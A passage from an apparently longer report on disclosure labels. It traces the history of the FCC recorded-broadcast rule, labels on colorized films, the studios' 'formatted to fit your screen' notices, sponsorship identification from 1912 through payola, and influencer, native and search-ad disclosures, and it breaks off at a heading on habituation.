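For decades the FCC hardly enforced what remained of the rule, but then it reached two settlements in one year. The earlier case concerned *HealthLine Live*, a health call-in programme on KRLA, a station near Los Angeles, and on other stations owned by Salem Media. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Salem Media Group, Inc* (2020), the commission received a complaint in August 2017 that the programme was a recording. Salem confirmed this and conceded that the host had several times suggested he was speaking to callers live, and that the title and the calls would give listeners the same impression. Broadcast Law Blog (2020), written by broadcasting lawyers, adds that the repeats continued for months after the host had died.

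In January 2020, Salem admitted breaking the rule, paid $50,000 and agreed to a three-year compliance plan with staff training and regular reports. Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2020) described the case as the FCC's first public enforcement of the rule in recent years. According to Broadcast Law Blog, many broadcasters had probably not known the rule existed.

In December 2020, Magic Broadcasting, the owner of the Florida station Island 106, agreed to pay $125,000. The station had promised prizes to people who called at set times during the afternoon, but the afternoon presenter was recorded, and people who complained to the FCC pointed out that nobody was in the studio to answer. Radio & Television Business Report's *Don McCoy’s Magic Money Order, Courtesy of The FCC* says that the station allegedly aired recorded calls between its employees and their friends, who posed as contestants.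 The $125,000 is a poor guide to what breaking the live broadcast rule costs, because the settlement also covered broken tower lights, an out-of-date tower registration and a scavenger hunt that the station kept promoting after a listener had found the prize.

Both cases began with complaints, and both involved programmes that invited the audience to phone in. A listener who calls and gets no answer, or who works out that the studio must be empty, has evidence of a breach. If a station in 1940 had failed to announce a dance record, few listeners would have had evidence of it or reason to complain. The narrower rule is easier for the public to police, but two settlements are little evidence of how often stations comply, and nobody has audited that.

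The rule probably also affects broadcasters who have never faced an investigation. NBC tells viewers on the west coast that *Saturday Night Live* was recorded earlier for their time zone. Bradley advises stations to put a notice on any repeat of a phone-in show, partly so that listeners don't call in for nothing, and to avoid the word "live" in the titles of programmes they plan to repeat.

Much recorded speech falls outside the rule. Many music stations use voice tracking, in which presenters pre-record their remarks between songs, sometimes for several stations. Bradley, who is not a lawyer, thinks this needs no notice as long as presenters do not directly give the impression that they are live. Many listeners presumably believe they are. Under the present rule, the absence of a notice is therefore weak evidence that a voice on the radio is live, though it is somewhat better evidence that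 a station's claim to be live is true.

### Labels on colorized films

The radio rule survived in a narrower form, but a label can also disappear before the technology it discloses becomes normal. In the 1980s, companies began using computers to colour old black-and-white films for television and video. Directors and actors protested, and Congress held a two-year inquiry. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, Congress affirmed in the National Film Preservation Act of 1988 that film artists had a right to have audiences told about the original format and intent of their work.

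The act set up a board at the Library of Congress to help choose 25 important films a year for a national registry. Anyone who distributed a colorized or otherwise "materially altered" copy of a registry film had to label it. According to McNally's *Congressional Limits on Technological Alterations to Film*, the notice stated that the film had been altered without its creators' participation. Unaltered copies could carry a seal from the Library.

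Everyone agreed that colorized films were "materially altered", but the term caused trouble because television and video companies changed nearly every film they handled. They cropped wide pictures to fit square screens, a process called panning and scanning. They also sped films up slightly to fit time slots, which could cut the running time by 6 or 7% without most viewers noticing. The act exempted changes that followed customary practice and met the reasonable requirements of distribution. Under the Library's proposed guidelines, cropping would need a label if an average viewer could clearly perceive it, but cutting nudity, swearing or explicit violence would not.

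According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Act Amendments and Reauthorization of the National Film Preservation Act* (1991), the Library published its proposal in November 1989 and final guidelines in August 1990. The guidelines took effect in September 1990 for the first 25 films and in February 1991 for the next 50. Four months later, senators introduced a bill to abolish the labels. Congress repealed the 1988 act on 26 June 1992 (Justia, *1996 U.S. Code*, 1996), less than two years after the guidelines first took effect.

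Senator Patrick Leahy, who introduced the bill, gave several reasons in the Congressional Record's *National Film Preservation Act* (1991). Congress had passed the labelling provisions as part of a spending bill, without proper review by the responsible committees. Labels raised the larger question of whether directors and writers should have legal rights in films they did not own. The Librarian of Congress did not think he was qualified to decide what counted as a material alteration. Much of the film world also did not want a quarrel about labels to endanger the money and attention for preserving old films.

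None of these reasons is that colorization had become ordinary. McNally, writing while the guidelines were still in draft, reported that television programmers saw ratings for colorized films rise at first, but that the gains could later fade, apparently because the novelty was wearing off. Radio regulators had a fairly simple test, whether a sound came from a recording, and could refuse to renew a station's licence. The Library had to draw a line within a continuous range of alterations, did not license the industry, and wanted to give up the task.

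In the U.S. Congress's transcript of a 1995 House hearing, a witness for the directors said that the Turner company, which owned many of the colorized films, had bitterly opposed the act because of its labels. Yet within weeks of the act's passage, he said, Turner began to label all its colorized films, including those not on the registry. The witness wanted Congress to require more labels and wanted to show that they did no commercial harm, so his account of their effects is hardly neutral. But if he was right about Turner, the company went beyond a labeling requirement that was in force for less than two years.

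### "Formatted to fit your screen"

Cropping and cutting were much more common than colorization, and the studios wrote the label for these changes themselves. In October 1993, after talks with directors and writers failed, the Motion Picture Association of America announced a voluntary notice. The Los Angeles Times' *Studios, Boxer Battle Over Film Labels* (1995) quotes an example that begins "This film has been modified from its original version" and then explains that the film has been formatted for television and edited for content and length.

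Studios applied the notice widely. Jeffrey Eves, who represented video dealers, told the 1995 congressional hearing that after barely 20 months, 90% of the video titles in a check based on *Billboard* magazine carried it. Eves was arguing that Congress had no need to legislate, but his figure is still far above the 33% that Indicator found in its first audit of AI labels. The notice cost the studios little and strengthened their case against a law they feared much more.

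Directors objected that viewers learned almost nothing from the label. "Edited for content" could mean that the studio had removed thirty seconds or thirty minutes. The witness for the directors said that the same phrase appeared on family films with no sex or violence to cut, so viewers would draw the wrong conclusion about what was missing. A bill in the House would have required much more detail. Its sample label stated that 6 minutes and 22 seconds had been cut, and gave the names of the director and screenwriter who objected, along with their reasons.

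The studios called such labels disparaging. Jack Valenti, the association's president, urged studio heads to raise the matter when Senator Barbara Boxer, who supported the Senate version, asked for campaign contributions. The bills stalled, and the studios kept a notice that was accurate enough to defend but too vague to deter viewers.

The notice "modified to fit your TV screen" also began to turn into boilerplate, added whether or not it was true of the film. In a letter to Widescreen Review, a reader complained that it had become more of a generic disclaimer, and that related terms had been misused on labels so often that most consumers no longer knew what they meant. His example was *Casablanca*, which was made before widescreen films and needed no panning or scanning for a square television.

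The only detailed record of how long the notice lasted comes from collectors who catalogue the opening screens of videos and DVDs, so the dates are approximate. Company Bumpers Wiki dates one version from April 1994 to November 2014. AVID's *Sony Entertainment (Modified Screens)* dates Sony's main version from 1995 to 2007, with a brief return in 2009 and 2010. AVID's *Buena Vista/Walt Disney (Modified Screens)* dates Disney's from 1994 to 2000, with a reappearance in 2002. One Disney variant also told viewers that a black-and-white film had been colorized, so the studio was still disclosing colorization after Congress had stopped requiring it.

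These dates fit the spread of widescreen televisions, which removed most of the need to crop films for home viewing. Recorded sound lost most of its labels because nearly all music on the radio came to be recorded, whereas the formatting notice probably faded because fewer films were cropped.

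## Who keeps a label alive: sponsorship notices since 1912

The rule on recorded sound shrank as stations employed fewer musicians, the group with the most to gain from it. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002), a study of six American policies, argues that whether a disclosure rule weakens or grows depends largely on who bears its costs and who benefits. Most such rules put the costs on a few firms, which often already have a trade association and watch every change in the text. The benefits go to investors, shoppers or residents, who each gain a little and seldom organise. The firms therefore start with a large political advantage.

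Legislators usually pass these rules after a scandal, when public anger briefly outweighs the firms' advantage, and even then the firms win exemptions. Once the anger fades, markets change and firms find loopholes, but nobody has much reason to repair the rule. Fung and colleagues therefore call a rule sustainable only if it improves over time, meaning that it covers more of the problem, its information becomes more accurate and more people use it.

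They concluded that improvement depends on three conditions. Users need strong intermediaries, such as advocacy groups or ambitious politicians, who can interpret the information and keep up the pressure. The information has to be simple and easy to compare. And some disclosers have to benefit, perhaps because disclosure makes them look better than their competitors or spares them a stricter rule.

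### The six American cases

| What firms or organisations had to disclose | Who pressed for it after it passed | Record by 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Company finances (1933 and 1934) | Institutional investors, stock exchanges, analysts | Better scope, accuracy and use |
| Mortgage lending by banks (1975) | Community groups | Better scope, accuracy and use |
| Toxic chemicals released by factories (1986) | Environmental groups, the Clinton administration | Better scope and use, but firms still estimated their own figures |
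| Nutrients in packaged food (1990, in effect 1994) | Health and consumer groups, some food firms | Use rose and then slipped, scope both grew and shrank |
| Trade union finances (1959) | Almost nobody | Little change |
| Serious errors in hospitals (proposed 1999) | Nurses and consumer groups, against doctors and hospitals | Congress passed no law |

The mortgage law started weak and improved the most. It passed the Senate by 47 votes to 45, and at first banks had to report only the number and value of their loans in each small area, and only to people who asked at their offices. In 1977, Congress required banks to meet the credit needs of the places where they operated and told regulators to consider their record before approving mergers. Community groups could then use the figures to oppose a merger or bargain with the bank. In 1989, Congress also required banks to report the race, sex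 and income of applicants, including those they refused. Banks committed $8.8 billion in loans and investments under the 1977 act up to 1991, and more than $1 trillion between 1992 and 2000. Some banks learned to make money from these loans and came to support disclosure.

The union law had no comparable supporters. Congress passed it after Senate hearings exposed racketeering, and expected members to read their unions' accounts and discipline their leaders. For decades, members could see the accounts only by visiting a government reading room or by writing in and paying by the page for a technical form that could exceed a hundred pages. The Labor Department received about 8,000 requests in 1997, when the law covered 13 million union members, and most users of the accounts were academics or businesses. Few unions had an organised group independent of the officers whose spending the accounts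 described. In 2003 the labor secretary demanded far more detail, but Fung, Graham and Weil report in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that support for the change came from non-union businesses, not from members.

Nutrition labels fall between these two. Food firms accepted a national label partly to avoid a different one in every state, but restaurants and delicatessens won an exemption, and a 1994 law gave dietary supplements looser rules just as sales were rising. In industry surveys, about a third of shoppers in 1995 and 1996 said a label had recently made them stop buying a product, compared with 28% in 1997. The 2002 study counted nutrition labels among the policies that had improved, while the book says they improved only in some respects.

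These cases cannot test the theory, because Fung and colleagues used them to build it. The theory is also better at explaining why disclosure rules improve than why they survive. The union law, for example, did little for forty years but stayed in force throughout. Sponsorship notices, which tell an audience that someone paid for what it is reading or hearing, are a useful test because they were not among those cases and are much older than most of them.

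### From the mail to the airwaves

In August 1912, Congress added a labelling requirement to the Post Office's annual spending bill. Publishers who took money or anything else of value to print an article had to mark it "advertisement" or pay a fine of $50 to $500. They also had to publish the names of their owners and main creditors. A Senate committee justified these requirements by citing a common belief that many periodicals had secret owners whose interests readers could not know.

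Two New York newspaper publishers sued, arguing that the law abridged the freedom of the press. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Lewis Publishing Co. v. Morgan* (1913). Newspapers and magazines were mailed at a rate far below cost. By the government's figures, the Post Office made $70 million a year from letters and lost the same amount on periodicals. The court treated the label as a condition of this subsidy and declined to decide whether Congress could impose it on the press in general.

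One Utah newspaper's editorial, *Advertising*, called the rule "bunk" and complained that the big dailies' representatives had slept while it went through. It also argued that no honest publication needed such a law. If so, the label cost honest publications almost nothing while depriving their less honest competitors of a source of income.

The U.S. Code's *Editorials and other matter as "advertisements"* (2010) still makes it a crime to print paid matter without labeling it as an advertisement. It applies only to publications that use the special postal class, so a news website has no duty under it. The label reached other media because lawmakers copied the requirement.

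Congress first copied the 1912 law for radio. Kielbowicz and Lawson (2004), in *Unmasking Hidden Commercials in Broadcasting*, show that it modelled section 19 of the Radio Act of 1927 on that law and borrowed much of the wording. A station that received money, services or anything else of value for a broadcast had to announce who had paid for or furnished it. Congress could attach this duty to the privilege of using public airwaves, as it had attached the 1912 duty to subsidised mail. Representative Emanuel Celler wanted stations to use the word "advertising", but his amendment failed. The Communications Act of 1934 repeated the section as section 317, with trivial changes and no debate.

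The duty had little effect for the next ten years. Congress had aimed it at hidden sponsors, but radio's sponsors wanted credit and put their names in programme titles. Before 1944, the FCC's annual reports mentioned only three complaints under the section.

Political disputes revived the sponsorship notice. During the Second World War, unions complained that the large companies sponsoring news programmes influenced what the commentators said. Some stations also broadcast a series from the National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby, without naming the source, while the broadcasters' own code kept unions from buying airtime to reply. In the 1944 election campaign, stations ran party announcements without saying who was behind them, and a lawyer who was vice-chairman of New York's Liberal Party complained to the FCC.

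That December the FCC issued its first detailed rules. For a programme on politics or a controversial issue, a station had to identify whoever supplied money, scripts, recordings or performers, at the beginning and the end. For ordinary commercial programmes, the name of the company or product was enough. The broadcasters had negotiated this concession, and they welcomed the political rules. Their association's lawyer said the rules would stop a group from "cloaking its propaganda with the prestige of the particular station". The stations gained from disclosure, as the theory requires, because naming the real source protected their reputations. But the pressure came more from political rivals of the hidden sponsors than from any organisation of listeners.

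### Payola

In the 1950s, television took over much of radio's drama and comedy, and stations filled the time with records chosen by disc jockeys. Record companies and promoters paid many disc jockeys to play particular songs, a practice known as payola. Some more than doubled their salaries this way. People in the industry knew about the payments, but the FCC did nothing about them.

In 1959, while a House committee was investigating rigged television quiz shows, the president of a songwriters' guild wrote to tell it that bribery was determining which music got airtime. The committee widened its inquiry and found hidden payments well beyond music. A department store, for example, had paid $10,000 to have an employee appear as a contestant on *The $64,000 Question* and mention the store. That December, the Attorney General reported to President Eisenhower that "naked commercial selfishness"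 had too often been the main motive behind what broadcasters aired, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

The FCC reacted in March 1960 by announcing that free records and free props also required a notice. About 500 stations and other parties sent comments, and at the broadcasters' annual convention five commissioners gave four different interpretations of the announcement. The industry turned to Congress, where lawyers for the networks and the broadcasters' association helped the House committee draft an exemption.

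The resulting 1960 amendments no longer required stations to disclose goods supplied free, or at a nominal price, for use in a programme, unless the supplier got more of a mention than the use reasonably called for. They also added section 508, which extended the duty to everyone who makes or supplies a programme. Anyone who pays or accepts payment for a hidden promotion has to tell the next party in the chain, so that the station eventually learns of it and can announce it. Breaking this rule could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

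The exemption for free goods required fine distinctions, so the FCC published 36 examples in 1963. Broadcasters, FCC staff and the House committee had drafted most of them together. A record company could give a station one copy of a song without a notice, but several copies might count as payment. A game show host could describe the size of a refrigerator that a contestant might win, but needed a notice if he urged viewers to buy one. A travel film from a bus company could briefly show one of its buses on a highway without a notice, but could not dwell on it. The exemption is still in the FCC's *Sponsorship identification; list retention; related requirements* (2019).

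Film studios won a waiver for films made for cinemas, even if television later showed them. Broadcasters also defeated an FCC proposal to make them disclose their financial interest in things they promoted on air.

### Endorsements and foreign governments

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising in all media, issued guides on endorsements in 1980. They call for disclosure of any connection between a seller and an endorser that people would not expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. A film star in a commercial needs no notice because viewers assume she is paid, but an employee of the company who appears as an ordinary customer does. The FTC revised the guides in 2009 to deal with bloggers, and again in 2023, when it said that a disclosure had to be "difficult to miss". The guides are not binding law, so the FTC still has to prove in court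 that a practice is deceptive.

The FCC has expanded its disclosure requirements for programs from foreign governments. In 1962, during the Cold War, it reminded stations to name the governments behind political films. In 2021 it required stations that lease out airtime to find out whether the buyer is a foreign government or its agent and, if so, to disclose it on air. Stations have had to obtain written statements from buyers since March 2022, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *FCC Announces Effective Date of New Certifications from Buyers of Program Time*. In June 2024 the commission gave stations two ways to do the check. It also extended the check to paid public service announcements and advertisements on political issues, but not to advertisements for commercial products or by candidates.

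Disclosers have had some success resisting the paperwork. The FCC twice postponed the date for complying with the 2024 changes, which applied from 7 June 2026 to new and renewed leases. For announcements and issue advertisements, the FCC (2026) suspended the required checks for foreign government sponsorship for up to two years while it weighs their cost. A station that actually knows that a foreign government supplied such an item must still announce that fact. The commission said it had no evidence of any such items so far.

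### Why the duty spread

In just over a century, the duty to disclose sponsorship spread from newspapers to radio, television, endorsements and blogs, while the rule on recorded sound shrank. Four differences seem to explain why.

Scandals over hidden payments keep giving reformers an opening. The secret owners of 1912, the political announcements of 1944 and the bribed disc jockeys of 1959 all led to new rules. Playing phonograph records on the air without announcing them caused no comparable scandals. Covert payments continue despite the rules. In 2003, a clothing company disclosed that it had paid the winner of the talent show *American Idol* at least $10,000 to wear its jerseys on air. The winner had reportedly kept this from the producers, who had banned such deals.

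Competitors also suffer from hidden payments, and they are much better organised than audiences. Songwriters without money for bribes lost airtime to those with it. Unions lost arguments to business groups that posed as neutral. Television producers had reason to worry about hidden plugs, because Ford might refuse to advertise during a programme that secretly promoted Chrysler. Disclosure also helped station owners, since payola usually went to the disc jockey. Under section 508, employees who take such payments must tell their employers. During the payola scandal, some stations made staff sign statements about their dealings, and others fired disc jockeys.

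These groups fill the role that user organisations have in the theory, but their aims differ slightly. A competitor wants to stop a rival from cheating and does not much care whether the audience reads the notice. That may be why the duty to disclose has been more successful at staying in force and spreading than at getting people to notice the disclosures.

Whether someone paid is also a fairly clear yes-or-no question, and payments tend to leave evidence. A regulator can ask for a contract, a bank statement or a witness. The Library of Congress had nothing similar to settle whether a film was "materially altered". Payment is harder to define when it takes the form of free records, hotel rooms or refrigerators, and Congress reduced the disclosure duty in those cases.

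Unlike recorded music, paid persuasion remained harmful after it became common. Advertisers hide payments because people trust unpaid opinion more, and hiding them remains useful as long as some opinion is unpaid.

A sponsorship notice can also be informative when everything is sponsored, because it usually names the sponsor. Suppose every programme on a station has a sponsor, and each of 100 companies is equally likely to be the one. The word "sponsored" alone then gives listeners no information, but the company's name gives them log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, unless they already know it. Section 317 has always required the name. The 1912 law requires only the word "advertisement", so how informative its label is depends more on whether there are both paid and unpaid articles.

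### The objection that nobody enforces the rules

A sceptic could argue that these laws have lasted because they are rarely enforced. Firms have no reason to fight a rule that costs them nothing, and legislators can extend it after each scandal to show that they have acted.

Much in the FCC's record supports this view. Detailed rules did not appear until 17 years after the 1927 act, and the FCC's only sustained enforcement before the payola scandal produced no penalties. In 1958, the National Association of Manufacturers paid a Washington television station to film daily summaries of Senate hearings on a strike at the Kohler plumbing company. It then gave the films to other stations with a script that named only the Washington station as the source. The FCC found that at least 28 stations had broken the rules, but it decided that none had done so wilfully and only put a note in their files.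 Storer Broadcasting was one of the companies involved. The FCC's chairman, John Doerfer, had accepted favours from Storer, and he resigned in March 1960 after Congress learned of further contacts between them.

When the FCC tried to apply the duty strictly that same month, Congress overruled it within the year. Broadcasters evidently accepted section 317 on the understanding that the FCC would not read it too literally.

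Later cases are few, but not all are minor. The Pacifica Foundation admitted that hosts on its New York station, WBAI, had promoted their own products, including nutritional supplements, without the required notice. It agreed to a compliance plan and paid a small penalty, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FCC Charges Broadcaster With Violating Sponsorship ID Rules*. Cases against big companies have involved much larger sums. In 2007, four radio groups paid a combined $12.5 million to settle an FCC payola investigation. In 2017, the commission proposed a fine of about $13.4 million against Sinclair Broadcast Group for airing paid segments about a cancer institute that resembled news reports.

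The FCC was never the only enforcer. During the payola scandal, the Federal Trade Commission filed complaints against at least 103 record companies, treating the payments as unfair competition, and prosecutors in several states investigated commercial bribery. The television network ABC made Dick Clark, the country's best-known music presenter, sell his stakes in music businesses. CBS stopped accepting free prizes for its game shows, but resumed after finding that prizes for a single daily programme cost $100,000 a year.

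Weak enforcement probably helped section 317 survive its first decades, and the fear of strict enforcement explains the exemption for free goods. But weak enforcement cannot explain why the duty to disclose sponsors kept spreading, because the FCC rarely enforced the rule on recorded material either, and that rule shrank. Both rules applied to the same stations under the same regulator, but only hidden payment kept creating victims with the money and organisation to complain.

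## Labels that remain but go unnoticed: search ads, native ads and influencers

The competitors who did most to preserve the duty to disclose sponsorship had little reason to care whether audiences noticed the disclosures. Users may miss a label because the discloser omits it or makes it faint or vague. They may also have seen it so often that they no longer respond to it, which psychologists call habituation. Online advertising offers good evidence on these failures because researchers can count the labels on millions of posts and track readers' eyes across a page.

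### Missing labels

Influencers earn money by promoting products to their social media followers. One common method is affiliate marketing, in which they post personalised links to shops and receive a commission on the resulting sales. Viewers cannot easily tell that influencers earn money from these links, so the FTC's endorsement guides call for a disclosure close to the recommendation.

Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty (2018), in *Endorsements on Social Media*, measured how often YouTube and Pinterest users disclose affiliate links. In August and September 2017 they collected 515,999 YouTube videos and about 2.1 million Pinterest pins, which are images that link to a web page. They sampled using fragments of the identifiers that the sites assign, because keyword searches would have biased the samples towards the chosen keywords, and the sites' lists of related videos and pins favour popular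 content. They then followed every link and looked for address patterns used by 33 affiliate marketing companies. They found affiliate links in 3,472 videos and 18,237 pins. Only 10.5% of those videos and 7.0% of those pins had any disclosure in their descriptions.

The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers searched only English descriptions, which made up about 65% of the affiliate videos and 63% of the pins. If the reported rates are shares of all affiliate content, as the researchers state, the rates for English descriptions alone would be about 16% for videos and 11% for pins. Creators might also have disclosed the links in the video or image itself, although the researchers checked 20 videos and 20 pins by eye and found no such case.

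About two-thirds of the disclosures did little more than mention an "affiliate link". The FTC considers this insufficient because people may not know what the term means. Some YouTubers asked viewers to support the channel by shopping through the links, without explaining how that worked. Only 1.8% of the affiliate videos and 2.4% of the pins explained that the creator earned a commission.

In an online study, 1,791 participants saw real videos and pins with different disclosures added, and the wording made a difference. On Pinterest, the full explanation raised participants' ability to identify the advertisement by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8. The researchers found no effect on YouTube, where the description sits below the video people came to watch. Even when the researchers put the disclosure directly in front of participants, the short "affiliate link" version was half as effective as the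 explanation.

In 2024, consumer authorities in 22 EU member states, Norway and Iceland ran a broader check, covering the posts of 576 influencers. ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* reports that 97% posted commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it. Because the 20% counts only influencers who label consistently, the share of advertisements with a label could be well above it. But many of the labels were weak. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that 38% of the influencers did not use the platforms' own labels, such as Instagram's "paid partnership". Some wrote "collaboration" (16%) or "partnership" (15%) instead. Only 34% made the disclosure visible without the reader having to click "read more" or scroll.

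Compliance can be much better than this. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024) compared several countries over time and found that German influencers disclosed most of their sponsored posts. The researchers credit Germany's strict rules, though a comparison of countries cannot rule out other causes. Influencers may still have a motive to hide payment, because undisclosed ads in Germany and the United States got more likes and comments on average than disclosed ones, partly because a few did extremely well. In Brazil, disclosed ads did better.

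The rules for influencers resemble those for broadcasters but are harder to enforce. An American radio station has a licence to lose and lawyers who read the regulations, whereas an influencer may be one person with a phone, and regulators can check only a tiny fraction of posts. Publicity about enforcement may help a little. Mathur and colleagues found that disclosure was most common in the YouTube category that includes fashion and beauty, at about 22.5% after an adjustment for prolific creators, and they suspect that creators there had heard about the FTC's guidelines. On Pinterest, the rates for fashion and beauty were between 0.5% and 2.5%.

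### Native advertisements

Readers often miss disclosure labels. This is a particular problem with native advertisements, which imitate the articles or listings around them, so the label may be the only sign that someone paid for the piece.

Wojdynski and Evans (2016), in *Going Native*, ran two experiments on how readers recognise native advertisements. In the first, participants read a page with two stories, one editorial and one a native advertisement. The researchers made 12 versions of the advertisement with different labels, according to Brandknew's *Consumers Can’t Tell Native Ads From Editorial Content*. Fewer than one participant in ten recognised it as paid content. Participants recognised the advertisement more often when the label was in the middle or at the bottom of the page than when it was at the top, and when it contained the word "advertising" or "sponsored". Position mattered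 because more people looked at labels in some places than in others.

Participants who recognised the advertisement generally thought worse of it. A publisher that makes its label clearer may therefore annoy both readers and the advertiser.

Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* reports that most publishers put the label at the top. In a related experiment it describes, explicit wording in a visually prominent format made people significantly more likely to recognise a native advertisement, and a sponsor's logo may have helped a little. Readers who reach a label in the middle of an article have already read half of it. In television research reviewed by Mathur and colleagues, viewers understood sponsored segments better when the disclosure came first. An early disclosure may work better on television because viewers have to sit through the opening, while web readers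 go straight to the headline and skip what is above it.

The FTC's *An Exploration of Consumers’ Advertising Recognition in the Contexts of Search Engines* (2017) supports this explanation with an eye-tracking test of original and clearer labels. Participants thought aloud while viewing the pages, and the staff did not ask them about advertising until the last set, to avoid prompting them to look for it. On one page, the staff moved the words "Advertisement by Instaflex" from the top right corner to just above the headline. Most participants who saw the new version looked at the label, but many who saw the original did not. So a label at the top of a page can work if it is where people start to read.

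Across all 17 advertisements or groups of advertisements, the clearer labels raised average recognition from about 47% to about 68%. The staff changed several features at once, including colour, size, wording and position, so they could not tell how much each change contributed. The evidence is weaker for search results than for native articles, because about three-quarters of the improvement for search results came from a drop in cases where scorers could not decide whether a participant had recognised the advertisement.

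Many participants still failed to recognise some of the advertisements. One was an article on the *Chicago Tribune*'s site, paid for by a hair salon, which many missed even after the staff changed its label from "Brand Publishing" to "Paid Post". Most of those who failed to recognise it as an advertisement had looked at the label. The staff suggested that the words were not clear enough to overcome the impression that a well-known newspaper had written the piece. Most participants did recognise an unlabelled advertisement for burglar alarms, which opened on a different website from the magazine that linked to it.

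People can also misunderstand an icon they notice. Advertisers use a small symbol called AdChoices to mark advertisements targeted using a person's browsing history. Research cited by Mathur and colleagues found that many users thought clicking on it would bring up more advertisements or more about the product. In another test, participants using phones could not find or click on it.

### Search advertisements since 2002

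Search engines place paid results among organic results, which they choose for relevance. In July 2001 the campaign group Commercial Alert complained to the FTC that seven companies did not clearly disclose which results were paid. Google was not one of them. The FTC (2002) took no formal action, but its staff wrote to search engines telling them to label paid results clearly and conspicuously. The seven companies ran 12 search sites, 11 of which already kept paid results separate. The staff thought that "Sponsored Links" was a step in the right direction and that "Spotlight", "Resources" and "Featured Listings" were too ambiguous.

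Google has redesigned its labels many times since then. The table is based on Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results* and, for the wording up to 2010, on Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), *Advertising Disclosures*.

| Period | Background of ads above the organic results | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2007 | Blue | "Sponsored links" |
| 2007 to 2010 | Yellow, briefly green | "Sponsored links" |
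| 2010 to 2013 | Violet, then yellow, then a paler yellow | "Ads" from November 2010 |
| 2014 | None | "Ad" on a small yellow box beside each ad |
| 2016 | None | "Ad" on green, the colour of the web addresses |
| 2017 | None | "Ad" in green with a thin green border |
| 2019 (phones), 2020 (computers) | None | "Ad" in black, without a border |
| 2022 (phones) | None | "Sponsored" in bold black on its own line |

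In 2013 the FTC wrote to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones because paid results had become harder to tell from unpaid ones. Its staff recommended more prominent shading with a clear outline, a distinct border, or both. Google removed the shading within months. The economist Benjamin Edelman, who consults for several of Google's competitors, criticised this as the opposite of what the FTC had asked for. *Google's Advertisement Labeling in 2014* (Edelman, 2014) reports that Google understood the letter to allow either visual cues or text labels. The letter permitted any method that consumers would notice and understand.

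Edelman measured the shade behind Google's top-of-page ads on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It went from 0.935 in 2007 to 0.960 in 2013 and 1 in 2014. The fading was not steady, because the shades Google used in 2002, between 0.943 and 0.970, were already lighter than the 2007 one. The new "Ad" box also had advantages over the "Ads" label of 2010, because it was about twice as large in area and stood next to each advertisement rather than in a corner. But Google reduced the box's width from 40 pixels in early tests to 22 by the summer of 2014.

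The 2020 change caused the most protest. Google put website logos beside the organic results, in the same place as the "Ad" label, so that both kinds of listing had the same layout. It began testing alternatives almost immediately. In 2022 it returned to the word "Sponsored", having dropped "Sponsored links" in 2010. Search Engine Roundtable's *Official* (2022) reports that Google said it wanted a prominent and clear label for different kinds of paid content, although most participants in interviews that Consumer WebWatch conducted in 2003 had found such labels vague. One thought that "sponsored sounds like charity".

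Google has since grouped text ads under a single, larger "Sponsored results" heading that stays on the screen as people scroll, with a button to hide the ads. This is probably Google's most prominent label since it stopped shading ads, and it adopted the label under the same general duty that had allowed its smaller ones.

### What the wording and the shading changed

Edelman and Gilchrist tested a plainer label by secretly altering search pages. Participants used a browser window supplied for the study to look for websites that sold mattresses and for information on cancer treatments. Ads were labeled "Sponsored links", "Ads" or "Paid Advertisement". People who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked on 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored links" and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads". They also reported more accurately how many ads they had clicked on. The effect was largest for commercial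 searches and for people with little education or online experience. Google's switch from "Sponsored links" to "Ads" made no statistically significant difference.

Removing the shading had a large but mostly temporary effect, judging by figures from the discount site Groupon that Edelman quotes. Before the change, Groupon received about 15% more clicks from organic results than from paid ones. Afterwards, it at one point received 75% more from paid results than from organic ones. Three months later, most users had nearly gone back to skipping the ads. They had learned to recognise ads by the coloured background and needed a few months to learn the new sign. The figures cover only one company, and many of the people who clicked were looking for Groupon anyway, so the main effect of their clicking an ad was that Groupon had to pay Google for the visit.

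Even the shaded ads had confused many people. Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users in December 2013 for *An Empirical Investigation On Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (2017). Participants had to mark all the ads, or all the organic results, on five screenshots of Google pages. The share who marked everything correctly ranged from 35% on a search about taxes to 7.6% on a search for laptops, where the page also included product boxes that were not ads at the time. Nine in ten participants rated their search skills as good or very good, but on most tasks those who rated themselves higher did no better.

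This is a strict test, since anyone who missed even one ad failed it. On the tax search, 66% marked only ads, and 18% marked at least one organic result as an ad. Knowing that ads exist helped, as 47% of those who had said that paid and unpaid results could be told apart marked the tax page perfectly, compared with 25% of those who had said they couldn't be.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked an easier question in surveys years apart and got similar results. When Google marked ads with an orange "Ad" box, only half of adult search users identified them as advertising, according to Information Today's *Media literacy in the UK*. Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* gives the share as 51%, with 59% among over-65s and 37% among people aged 16 to 24, who grew up with labelled search ads.

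Young people are fairly good at recognising advertising in general. Ofcom showed teenagers aged 13 to 17 an Instagram post of the actress Sydney Sweeney holding a Samsung phone. According to YouthLink Scotland's *AI is on the rise*, 68% were both confident that they could recognise online advertising and able to identify this post as marketing. They may have relied less on any label than on knowing why a film star would pose with a phone.

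Some researchers doubt that missed labels do much harm. Sahni and Nair ran field experiments with restaurant ads in mobile search and found little sign that the ads tricked users into visiting the restaurants. Users tended to see an ad and later click on the restaurant's organic listing, which suggests they had considered the restaurant first. Sahni and Nair concluded that clear disclosure benefits the platform and the advertisers as well as the public. Their result makes sense for restaurant searches, where an ad can be as useful as any other listing, but it is less reassuring for searches about cancer treatments. It is also hard to reconcile with the drop in clicks that Edelman and Gilchrist measured.

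### Habituation

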